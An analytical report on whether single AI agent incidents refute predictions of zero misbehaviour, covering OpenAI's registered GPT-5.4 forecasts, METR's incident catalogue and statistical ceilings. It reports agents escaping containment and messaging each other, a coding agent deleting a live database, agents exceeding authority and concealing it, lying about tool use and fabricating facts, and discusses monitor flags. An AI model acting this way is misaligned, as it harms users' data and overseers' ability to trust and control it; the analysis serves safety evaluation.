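OpenAI had also received several warnings from the earlier activity. On 26 May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face incident began, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in another test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI repaired the system after an outage in early July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed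 and failed to act on.

If OpenAI had registered a prediction that no agent would gain disallowed internet access, that prediction would have failed in May. A written resolution rule would have required someone to record the failure. Having that record might not have prevented the July attack, but it would have made it harder to treat each event as an isolated technical problem.

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were grouping incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic's tests had been connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access deliberately. He saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure. This only partly fits the OpenAI case, where monitoring raised alerts but the response failed to stop the activity.

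### A catalogue without a total number of runs

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. The catalogue therefore refutes the claim that agents never act this way outside tests.

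The catalogue cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs produced its 44 cases. It could have been a million or a billion. The catalogue is also a poor guide to which developer's agents are safest. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but that may be because Anthropic published more details.

A list like this is more useful for deciding what a test should look for. METR scores each case by how far the agent exceeded its authority and how much it tried to hide, and 25 cases involve some of both. A developer can use such examples to define an incident or to plant similar cases when testing a monitor.

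The catalogue also contains zero cases of agents taking effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs. This is weak evidence that agents won't do so, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing total by recreating incidents and running agents on them repeatedly. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports and built 108 simulations based on 96 of the incidents. They corrected 76 of the original records, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name, and found that two others conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished television season, but the broadcaster investigated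 and concluded that human error was to blame.

Each simulation also had a control that left out only the suspected cause. In one real incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The simulation gave agents software tests that used the live database, while the tests in the control used a temporary one. Current models deleted live data in about half of the simulation runs and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the simulations, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause, but in at most 1% of runs without it.

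So an agent could complete many ordinary tasks without an incident and still fail often when a particular hazard is present. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the harm rate even for simulations in which no agent caused harm. The bound is about 20% after 15 runs without harm and about 11% after 30.

### Measured violation rates

*The Agent Knew*, an October 2026 study, measured how often newer models in a controlled test took an important action after reading that it was forbidden. The test used pairs of simulated tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the agent had permission to take the action. The rates for four open models ranged from 2% to 13%.

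| Model | Violation rate | Chance that 50 runs are all clean | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 0.1% | 22 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 8% | 59 |
| Muse | 3% | 22% | 99 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 36% | 149 |

At these rates, a prediction of zero violations would soon fail. Even Qwen3.8 has only about a 5% chance of completing 150 runs without one. This calculation assumes independent runs, but the tasks came from only 24 templates. If the violations were concentrated in a few templates, a developer who tested only the others could go much longer without seeing one.

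Unlike METR's catalogue, the study has a known number of runs, so it provides an estimated rate, but only for tasks designed to tempt agents into breaking a rule. Wang and colleagues likewise exposed the agent to a hazard in every incident they simulated. Neither study shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where most tasks may contain no such temptation or hazard.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 made some kinds of unauthorised attempts in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is the closest figure for real use, but it can't be compared directly with the 2% to 13% in the October study, because a single run may contain many completions and the two sources count different behaviours.

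The incident rate in use depends on how often a risky situation arises and how often the agent fails when it does. Suppose a hazard like Replit's shared database is present in one task in 10,000 and an agent fails in a quarter of those tasks, for an overall rate of one in 40,000. A prediction of no incidents in the next 20,000 tasks would come true about 61% of the time, but a million tasks would produce about 25 incidents on average. Simulations can estimate how often the agent fails when the hazard is present, but estimating how often the hazard occurs requires records of real work.

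## What happened when OpenAI registered a prediction of no new misbehaviour?

OpenAI has a very large record of real work in people's conversations with ChatGPT, and it based its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on them. In March 2026 it also registered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur above a very low rate. An audit after release found no new type, so the prediction held. However, the prediction covered only new types of misbehaviour above that rate, so a single incident could not have refuted it.

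### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model that GPT-5.4 replaced. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The users never saw these new replies.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the new replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI's forecast for each category was the share of replies that the grader put in it.

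OpenAI froze the grader's instructions and later applied them to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March, days 7 to 21 after release. Freezing them prevented OpenAI from improving a forecast by redefining a lie after seeing the outcome. But the same grader produced both the forecast and the result, so its errors could cancel out. If it missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was twice as high.

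The main forecasts concern ChatGPT conversations, not long autonomous runs, and the grader judged only one reply in each conversation. The sample left out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' products built on the model, and conversations with attached files. If GPT-5.4 had deleted files in a new way while working as a coding agent, that would not have counted against the prediction.

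The forecasts also cover only two weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it. They caution that OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during these periods. Whatever the cause, this variation makes two weeks without new misbehaviour in March weaker evidence about June.

### Where the 0.003% comes from

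OpenAI registered three hypotheses. Two compared the accuracy of its forecasts with that of simpler methods. The third, H3, was that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% of replies or more. A type counted as new if it didn't fit any of the 20 categories under registered rules.

The 0.003% ceiling is the lowest rate at which OpenAI could be confident of noticing a new type. The study's appendix assumes that the audit would have perfect recall for any new type appearing at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new types. It limits the total chance of missing any type at or above the ceiling to 5%, which allows a 0.5% chance for each of the ten.

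The ceiling is therefore the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. When an event is rare and the sample is large, the count closely follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the average count, the chance of nine or fewer is the left side of this equation:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is λ = 20.0. A type that appears 20 times on average appears fewer than ten times in only one sample in 200. Dividing 20.0 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

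The table shows how much each choice affects the ceiling. When one occurrence is enough and there is only one type to consider, the calculation reduces to the rule of three.

| Occurrences required | New types allowed for | Average count (λ) | Ceiling for 700,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | one in 234,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | one in 132,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | one in 45,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | one in 35,000 |

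For a single type, requiring ten occurrences instead of one raises the ceiling about fivefold, from 3.0/N to 15.7/N, where N is the sample size. Allowing for ten types then raises it by only another 27%.

By the rule of three, 100,000 replies give about the same ceiling if it is enough to see one case of a single type. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about that many public conversations. OpenAI needed seven times as many because it wanted to see ten cases and to cover ten types.

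For each earlier model in the study, OpenAI had only about 200,000 conversations, which would have given a ceiling of one in 10,000.

### What the audit found

The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues report this in one sentence and describe it as consistent with H3. They don't report how many candidates the audit raised or how many the reviewers rejected. The audit may have raised no candidates, or several borderline cases that the reviewers assigned to existing categories.

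The assumption of perfect recall has little support. The best evidence for it comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations with that model, they found that their audit would have caught it before release. They call this "limited positive evidence" because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. OpenAI says calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it must have been far easier to find than a pattern in ten replies out of 700,000.

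If the audit could reliably recognise a new type of misbehaviour only after 50 occurrences, the ceiling would rise to about one in 10,000. OpenAI's searches before and after release both relied on automated auditing, so they could easily have missed the same types.

The prediction was also easier to satisfy because the existing categories are broad. A new way of lying about finished work would probably fall under "misrepresenting work completion". Known misbehaviour could also become more common without affecting H3, and some kinds did. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented information as true despite indicating otherwise in its written reasoning. That rate is more than 100 times the ceiling for a new type of misbehaviour.

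Still, H3 was not certain to hold. Of the two previous releases in the study, GPT-5.1 had brought a new type of misaligned behaviour and GPT-5.2 had not. Someone who predicted "nothing new" for each of the three releases after GPT-5 would have been wrong once.

### Why one incident could not refute it

H3 sets a ceiling on the rate of replies that show a new type of misbehaviour. If the audit had found one such reply, H3 would probably still be true, because one in 700,000 is a twentieth of the ceiling. Under the registered procedure, OpenAI could have found nine such replies and still concluded that H3 held.

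A tenth occurrence would have prevented OpenAI from drawing that conclusion, but it would not have refuted H3, because ten occurrences in 700,000 replies is half the ceiling. Evidence against the ceiling for a single type would have required at least 29 occurrences by the usual 5% standard. The registered procedure has no threshold for refuting H3. Its only possible outcomes are support for H3 or an open question.

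Predicting a ceiling helped OpenAI because a sample can support a ceiling but can't establish that a rate is zero. A prediction of no occurrences in the sample would have been easier to refute, including by mistake. If grading and review together produced one false alarm per million replies, that prediction would have had a 50% chance of failing because of false alarms alone.

Requiring ten occurrences also makes the assumption of perfect recall less implausible, because one strange reply may look like a random error but ten similar ones can reveal a pattern. Testing a prediction of zero occurrences would have required recognising an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour from a single example.

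However, H3 still allows many incidents. A new behaviour just below the ceiling could occur almost 2,900 times in a hundred million replies. That may be tolerable for calculator hacking, but not for an action that could do serious damage the first time it happened.

### The numerical forecasts

OpenAI's forecasts for the 20 known categories were easier to prove wrong because each gave a number. The table shows six of these forecasts, in replies per 100,000.

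| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

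The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues traced this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the users' messages came from the right period and any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible, especially for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. But they reached it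 after seeing the outcome, so forecasts for later models will be a better test.

Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Three are in the table, and the other two concerned replies that encourage emotional dependence and replies that claim experiences in the physical world. This pattern is a concern for anyone who wants to use a low forecast to support a prediction of zero.

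OpenAI's first hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's behaviour better than assuming the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. This score can't handle a forecast of exactly zero, so OpenAI adjusted its forecasts to keep them above zero. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

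If the two methods were equally good, the difference in each category could just as easily have favoured either one. To judge that average, OpenAI therefore reversed the 20 differences in every possible combination, which gives 1,048,576 results. About 66% of them were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66). The test gave no support to the hypothesis, though with only 20 categories it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

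Common behaviours have the most influence on the average score. The simulation forecast fabricated facts poorly, and without that category it would have had the better average score. Because OpenAI had registered the list of categories, it couldn't drop that one after seeing the result.

The simulation did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, beating GPT-5.2's rates in eight of them. Williams and colleagues note that it did so in only three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, but the comparison favours the simulation by design because it includes only categories in which the old rate turned out to be a poor forecast. Nobody could have known before release which categories those would be.

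The second hypothesis compared the simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's standard tests of restricted content, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The comparison was not very demanding, because OpenAI converted test scores into expected rates by fitting a separate line for each category to data from only three earlier models.

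### Changes to the registration

OpenAI first registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues say this was before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, but the model seems to have been released a day earlier. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (Willison, 2026) linked to the release on 5 March, and a window that opened on 12 March, seven days after release, implies the same date. The discrepancy makes little difference to the evidence, because the conversations that would decide the outcome had not yet happened.

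Some forecasts were also public by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) estimates from replayed conversations that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

On 20 April, 25 days after the window had closed, OpenAI amended the registration. It had made the simulation more realistic and replaced its numerical forecasts, but it kept the same categories, window, hypotheses and tests. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Outsiders can check the date of a registration, but they have to take OpenAI's word that nobody looked earlier. Team members could also have picked up impressions of the model's behaviour from ordinary use, though these would hardly have told them the rate of a behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies.

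After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. A programming error had made the forecasts from the standard tests worse, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts in the registration at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage.

| Version | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against standard tests |
|---|---|---|
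| Forecasts of 6 March | better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Only the 6 March forecasts could have informed a decision at about the time of release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts were made six weeks after release, too late to help decide whether to release the model, but they are useful evidence of how well the improved simulation could predict results that the team had not seen.

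The revision did not improve every forecast. For harassment, the final figure was 36.5 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the system card's 47 had been closer. (The comparison is rough, because the card's estimate ignores safety measures outside the model.)

These two corrections deserve less suspicion than most made after the outcomes are known, because both made OpenAI's own method look worse. The copying error had made GPT-5.2's rate look like a terrible forecast for fabricated facts, when it was a much better forecast than the simulation's. Under the registered scoring formula, that one wrong number accounts for essentially the whole change from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66. Williams and colleagues also say the final p = 0.047 should not count as confirmation of the second hypothesis, since they corrected the analysis after seeing the results.

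None of these changes affected H3, which doesn't depend on the numerical forecasts. OpenAI registered H3 six days before the window opened and did not revise it, so its timing is better documented than that of the final forecasts. The main doubts about H3 concern how much the audit could detect.

### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay than conversations. An agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original run, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

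The researchers used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. Another model saw the real ending of a run beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the tool simulator had none of the extra material, the model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals.

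This is encouraging, but the registered hypotheses covered only ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll's results are a reason not to extend those hypotheses to agents. When they used old public chats to predict GPT models' behaviour, their errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the other categories.

The number of runs also limits how low a rate of misbehaviour an audit can rule out. If an audit of 120,000 agent runs found no new type of misbehaviour, the H3 formula would give a ceiling of one run in 6,000. An agent that deleted files at just under that rate would still do so about three times in 20,000 tasks.

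## When does a single incident refute the prediction?

Nine incidents would not refute OpenAI's hypothesis, because it set a ceiling on the incident rate, with a registered limit of ten. A single incident could refute other predictions about the same model. An incident can count against a prediction if it contradicts the prediction, would be too improbable if the prediction were true, or gives the forecaster a bad score. A single deletion may do all three, or only give the forecaster a bad score.

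### Refutation by logic

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines. Anyone who accepts one report of such a machine must give up the law. Failed attempts to build one cannot prove the law, because nobody can search the whole universe for all time.

A claim that an agent cannot misbehave in a given way rules out all such incidents, and a zero-count prediction rules them out until a set date. One incident under the stated conditions refutes either.

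Popper points out that a false conclusion refutes the theory and its starting conditions taken together, so logic alone doesn't show which assumption was wrong. If a file disappears even though the operating system should have blocked the deletion, the permissions may have a gap, the developer may have protected the wrong folder, or a person may have deleted the file, as seems to have happened with the lost television season. A developer can therefore reasonably dispute whether an incident took place under the stated conditions, but if it did, the prediction is false.

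Popper requires a reproducible effect to refute a scientific theory, because a physicist who sees something only once can't rule out a mistake. But an agent that deletes a file in 1% of its attempts would get through ten repeats of a task without a deletion about 90% of the time. If a developer reruns the task ten times after a reported deletion and finds nothing, that doesn't show the report was a mistake.

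J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often an effect must be reproduced, and Popper replied in a footnote that in some cases it need not be reproduced at all. His example is a report of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. If the birds have died by the time a sceptic arrives, the sceptic can still question witnesses and read documents. Similarly, an agent's logs, together with a comparison of the disk before and after the run, can settle whether a deletion happened without anyone repeating it.

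People who want to keep a refuted theory can add an assumption, change a definition or cast doubt on the observer. Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black's warning, published in 1803, that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena." Popper accepts an added assumption if it makes the theory easier to test, and he treats a theory with a changed definition as a new theory that needs its own tests.

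If the developer blames a deletion on a misconfigured server, the deletion still refutes the original prediction unless that prediction excluded misconfigured servers from the start. The explanation is useful if the developer then predicts deletions on servers with the same fault and none on other servers, and tests both predictions.

### Why no incident contradicts a ceiling

A rate ceiling above zero is compatible with any number of incidents. Popper gives the example of a coin that lands on the same side every time. People will stop believing that it is fair, but a fair coin can produce a run of any length. Similarly, an agent with a true rate of one in 10,000 could delete files in three of its first ten runs, though the chance is only about one in eight billion.

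A defender of the ceiling could therefore blame bad luck forever. Popper shows the absurdity of this by pointing out that one could even explain gravity as a coincidence, since particles moving at random will at some point seem to obey its law for a while if the universe lasts long enough. Physicists reject such explanations and treat a probability claim as "practically falsified" when it is no longer useful for prediction. To match this practice, Popper proposes a rule that we should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. The rule is a decision about method, and the mathematics of probability doesn't require it.

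Much of science depends on deciding which results count as refuting a claim. According to the 2016 blog post *If you think it's a scandal to be without statistical falsification*, strict logical refutation occurs only with trite examples such as "all swans are white". Lakens (2017) describes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's alternative, in which researchers specify beforehand which results they will treat as inconsistent with a probabilistic theory. In 1971, Gillies published a falsifying rule for probability statements, which Popper welcomed in a later edition of his book as a most important contribution. Its basic idea is to treat a probability claim as false if the result falls in a range that would be very improbable if the claim were true.

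Low probability alone isn't enough to refute a prediction, however. Any exact sequence of five coin tosses has about a 3% chance, so after five tosses a critic could always point to the sequence that came up and call the coin unfair. Two people who choose different "improbable" ranges can also draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson choose the range most likely to catch a false claim, an approach that Gillies criticises.

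This dispute matters little for a rate ceiling, because only a high number of incidents can suggest that the true rate is above the ceiling. The parties still have to agree on what number is too high and which runs to include. If they don't specify the runs in advance, a critic can wait for an incident, include only the few thousand runs nearest to it, and claim that an incident in so few runs would be very unlikely if the true rate were within the ceiling.

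### How many runs can one incident overrule?

Suppose the parties agree to reject a ceiling p0 if a result at least as bad as the one observed would occur no more than 5% of the time at a true rate of exactly p0. The chance of at least one incident in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p0)^N. Keeping this at or below 0.05 requires, for small p0:

N × p0 ≤ −ln 0.95, or about 0.051

A single incident is therefore enough to reject a ceiling of one in 100,000 only if the agent makes no more than about 5,100 runs.

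For the developer's ceiling of one in 10,000, the limit is about 510 runs. One deletion in the 120 useful test runs would have been enough to reject the ceiling, because an agent that deletes at that rate has only a 1.2% chance of deleting anything in so few runs. The same agent would average two deletions in the 20,000 tasks from users, so one deletion there would be no evidence against the ceiling.

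In a similar case, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs in AISI's test. If someone had registered a prediction that this would happen in at most one run in 1,000 under those conditions, that single run would have been enough to reject it, because at that rate the chance of seeing any such run in 35 is only 3.4%. However, this calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they may not have been, because GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another agent had left behind.

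A test that one incident can decide is usually weak. With 5,100 runs and a ceiling of one in 100,000, an agent that misbehaves ten times as often as the ceiling allows has only a 40% chance of producing an incident. This chance is the power of the test. To reach 95% power, the average number of incidents must be about 3, which requires a true rate of about one in 1,700, or 58 times the ceiling. (The same factor of 58 appeared in the comparison of testing with use. In both cases it is the ratio between an average of 3 incidents, which makes at least one 95% likely, and an average of 0.051, which makes none 95% likely.)

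A developer can increase the test's power by making more runs and requiring more incidents to reject the ceiling. The table shows the most runs a test can include while keeping a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a ceiling of one incident per 100,000 runs.

| Incidents needed to reject the ceiling | Maximum runs | Power if the true rate is ten times the ceiling | True rate needed for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
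| 1 | 5,100 | 40% | 58 times the ceiling |
| 2 | 35,500 | 87% | 13 times |
| 3 | 81,800 | 99% | 7.7 times |
| 5 | 197,000 | over 99.9% | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 543,000 | over 99.9% | 2.9 times |

The extra power comes from the extra runs. If the developer stays at 5,100 runs but requires two incidents, the power against a tenfold excess falls from 40% to 9%. If the developer makes 35,500 runs and still rejects the ceiling after one incident, the test has a 30% chance of wrongly failing an agent exactly at the ceiling.

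The choice of standard also matters more here than in the cases Popper had in mind. He argued that physicists needn't specify exactly how improbable a result must be before they reject a theory, because with huge numbers of molecules the answer hardly changes. Similarly, if a coin is tossed a million times, the share of heads may differ from one half by up to about 0.10 percentage points at the 5% standard and about 0.16 at a 0.1% standard. But for a test decided by one incident, moving from 5% to 0.1% cuts the maximum number of runs from 5,100 to 100. Two reasonable people who have not agreed on a standard could easily disagree about whether the same incident refutes the same ceiling.

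### How much should a wrong forecast of zero cost?

A forecaster may attach a probability to a prediction, such as a 5% chance of at least one incident in the next 5,000 runs. An incident doesn't show that the 5% was wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. It does count against the forecaster's record, and there are two common ways to measure by how much.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability of an incident and the outcome, which is 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there wasn't. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability they really believe.

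| Stated chance of an incident | Brier score if none occurs | Brier score if one occurs | Logarithmic score if none occurs | Logarithmic score if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Suppose two developers each forecast the chance of an incident in 20 periods, and each has an incident in one period. The developer who said 0% every time has a total Brier score of 1.00, and the one who said 5% every time has 0.95. That difference is so small that a developer could easily choose to forecast 0% anyway, for the sake of making the stronger claim. Under logarithmic scoring, the total is infinite for the 0% forecasts and 4.0 for the 5% forecasts.

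The penalty is infinite because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A forecaster's total score reflects the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes, and a single zero makes that probability zero. Later successes can't change that, which is harsh if the only incident turns out to be a clerical error. But someone who believes the chance is zero should be willing to bet any amount against an incident, and few developers would. The logarithmic score is the better choice when the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" matters, as it does for a prediction of zero.

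The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the advice never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken." The reason for the rule is that Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence.

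Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that an agent can get around its file permissions. Two independent records then appear, each 100 times as likely if the agent did so as if it didn't. The developer's probability should rise to about 91%. A colleague who started at zero would stay there however many records arrived, and would have to conclude that all of them were mistaken. Starting at zero would be justified only if getting around the permissions were logically impossible, and it isn't, because someone may have configured them wrongly.

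Cromwell's rule allows someone to believe that the incident rate may be exactly zero. The developer in the earlier example followed the rule by giving a 50% chance to a working block. If a genuine deletion then occurs under the stated conditions, the probability of a perfect block falls to zero. This is the Bayesian counterpart of refuting an impossibility claim.

Forecasts based on counts need an adjustment to follow the rule, because zero incidents in 1,000 runs would otherwise give a forecast of 0% for the next run. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number a to the count of incidents and the same number to the count of clean runs:

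forecast for the next run = (incidents + a)/(runs + 2a)

After 1,000 clean runs, a = 1 (the uniform prior) gives a 0.10% chance of an incident on the next run, and a = 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior) gives 0.05%. If an incident then occurs, the logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 7.6. With a = 0.000001, the forecast is about one in a billion and the score is 20.7. Smoothing makes the penalty finite, but its size then depends largely on the choice of a. Anyone who adjusts a forecast in this way, as OpenAI did, should register the adjustment along with the forecast.

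### A flag is not yet an incident

All of this assumes that the incident is real, but some of the flags raised by monitoring software are false alarms. If the software averages one false alarm per 10,000 runs, a prediction of "no flags" over 5,000 runs would fail 39% of the time (1 − e^(−0.5)) for an agent that never misbehaves. Over 20,000 runs, it would fail 86% of the time.

A single flag may well be false even if the agent does sometimes misbehave. Suppose the true incident rate is one in 100,000 and the monitor catches every incident. It then raises about ten false alarms for each real incident, so only about one flag in 11 is real. Rejecting a ceiling of one in 100,000 because of one flag in 5,100 runs would have an actual error rate of about 43%, not 5%.

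People can reduce this problem by checking each flag. Reviewers in AISI's study of research sabotage confirmed none of the flags they checked, so a prediction of no confirmed sabotage would have held, even though a prediction of no flagged sabotage would have failed.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one false alarm in 20, an agent that never misbehaves has about a 2.5% chance of failing a prediction of zero over 5,000 runs, which is probably tolerable. If they also dismiss one real incident in five, the detection rate falls by a fifth, and the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate from a clean record rises by a quarter. Reviewing flagged runs can remove incidents from the count but can't add any that the monitor missed. A developer who is strict about confirming incidents therefore protects the prediction from false alarms but also makes it easier to satisfy.

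How much a single incident should count depends on the behaviour. A program that compares the disk before and after a run can detect a missing file almost without error, so one flag is strong evidence. Deciding whether an agent "tried to deceive the user" takes judgement, and careful reviewers may disagree. If one incident can refute a prediction about such behaviour, the result may depend on a single disputed decision.

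### Twenty predictions at once

A developer may register separate predictions of zero for file deletion, skipped approvals, false reports and other kinds of misbehaviour. If there are 20 predictions, each with an independent 95% chance of coming true, one will fail on average, and the chance that all 20 come true is only about 36% (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

A developer who makes 20 independent predictions at 95% confidence should expect one to fail. If that confidence were justified, the chance of four or more failures would be only 1.6%, so that many would be good evidence that the developer was overconfident. If 100 such predictions all came true, which has a 0.6% chance, the developer was probably too cautious or counted incidents too leniently.

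If the developer instead claims that there will be no misbehaviour of any of the 20 kinds, one incident of any kind refutes the claim. For this combined prediction to have a 95% chance of coming true, each of its 20 parts needs a 99.74% chance, so each may fail only about once in 390 times.

These figures assume that the predictions are independent, but the same fault may cause several kinds of misbehaviour. If all 20 predictions always succeed or fail together, the combined prediction has a 95% chance of success. If no two ever fail in the same period, that chance could be zero, because 20 separate failure rates of 5% add up to 100%. The 36% is a reasonable middle case, but a developer who knows that several behaviours share a cause should treat them as one prediction.

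Rate ceilings have a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses the same runs to test 20 ceilings of one in 100,000, each for a different kind of incident, and will reject a ceiling after one incident of its kind. Keeping the chance of any wrongful rejection at 5% limits the test to about 256 runs, compared with 5,100 for one ceiling, and a test that short would hardly ever detect anything. With so many ceilings, rejecting each one after a single incident is practical only if the developer accepts that some rejections will be mistakes.

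### One incident or several?

The best argument for letting a single incident refute the prediction is that everyone can understand the rule. Nobody has to calculate a threshold or agree on a significance level, and a journalist or customer can check the outcome. The rule also suits harms that nobody would accept even once. If an incident means wiping a customer's live database, requiring ten incidents would let the developer claim success after nine customers had lost their data.

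Letting a single incident refute the prediction also makes testing risky for an honest developer. If an agent's true rate is one in 100,000, a prediction of zero has a 1% chance of failing over 1,000 runs and a 63% chance over 100,000. Because more testing of the same agent makes failure more likely, the developer may decide to test less. A ceiling avoids this problem because the number of incidents it allows can rise with the number of runs.

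Developers may also be tempted to define incidents away. If incidents average 0.5 over the period, a prediction of zero fails because of exactly one incident in 77% of the cases where it fails, and changing the verdict on that run would turn the failure into a success. With a limit of ten and an average of ten incidents, only 23% of failures depend on a single run. The developer still has a motive to argue about borderline cases under the higher limit, but winning one argument is less likely to change the result.

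A limit above one has its own weakness when incidents come in groups, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because the verdict can depend on whether a group counts as one incident or several. A limit of one gives the same verdict either way.

Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate whether an incident refutes a claim from what to do about it. If an agent wipes one database in 100,000 tasks, a ceiling of one in 100,000 is still entirely plausible, but the developer should probably stop the agent. The ceiling may have been set too high for that kind of harm. Conversely, 30 needless questions to users might decisively refute a ceiling without giving anyone a reason to withdraw the agent.

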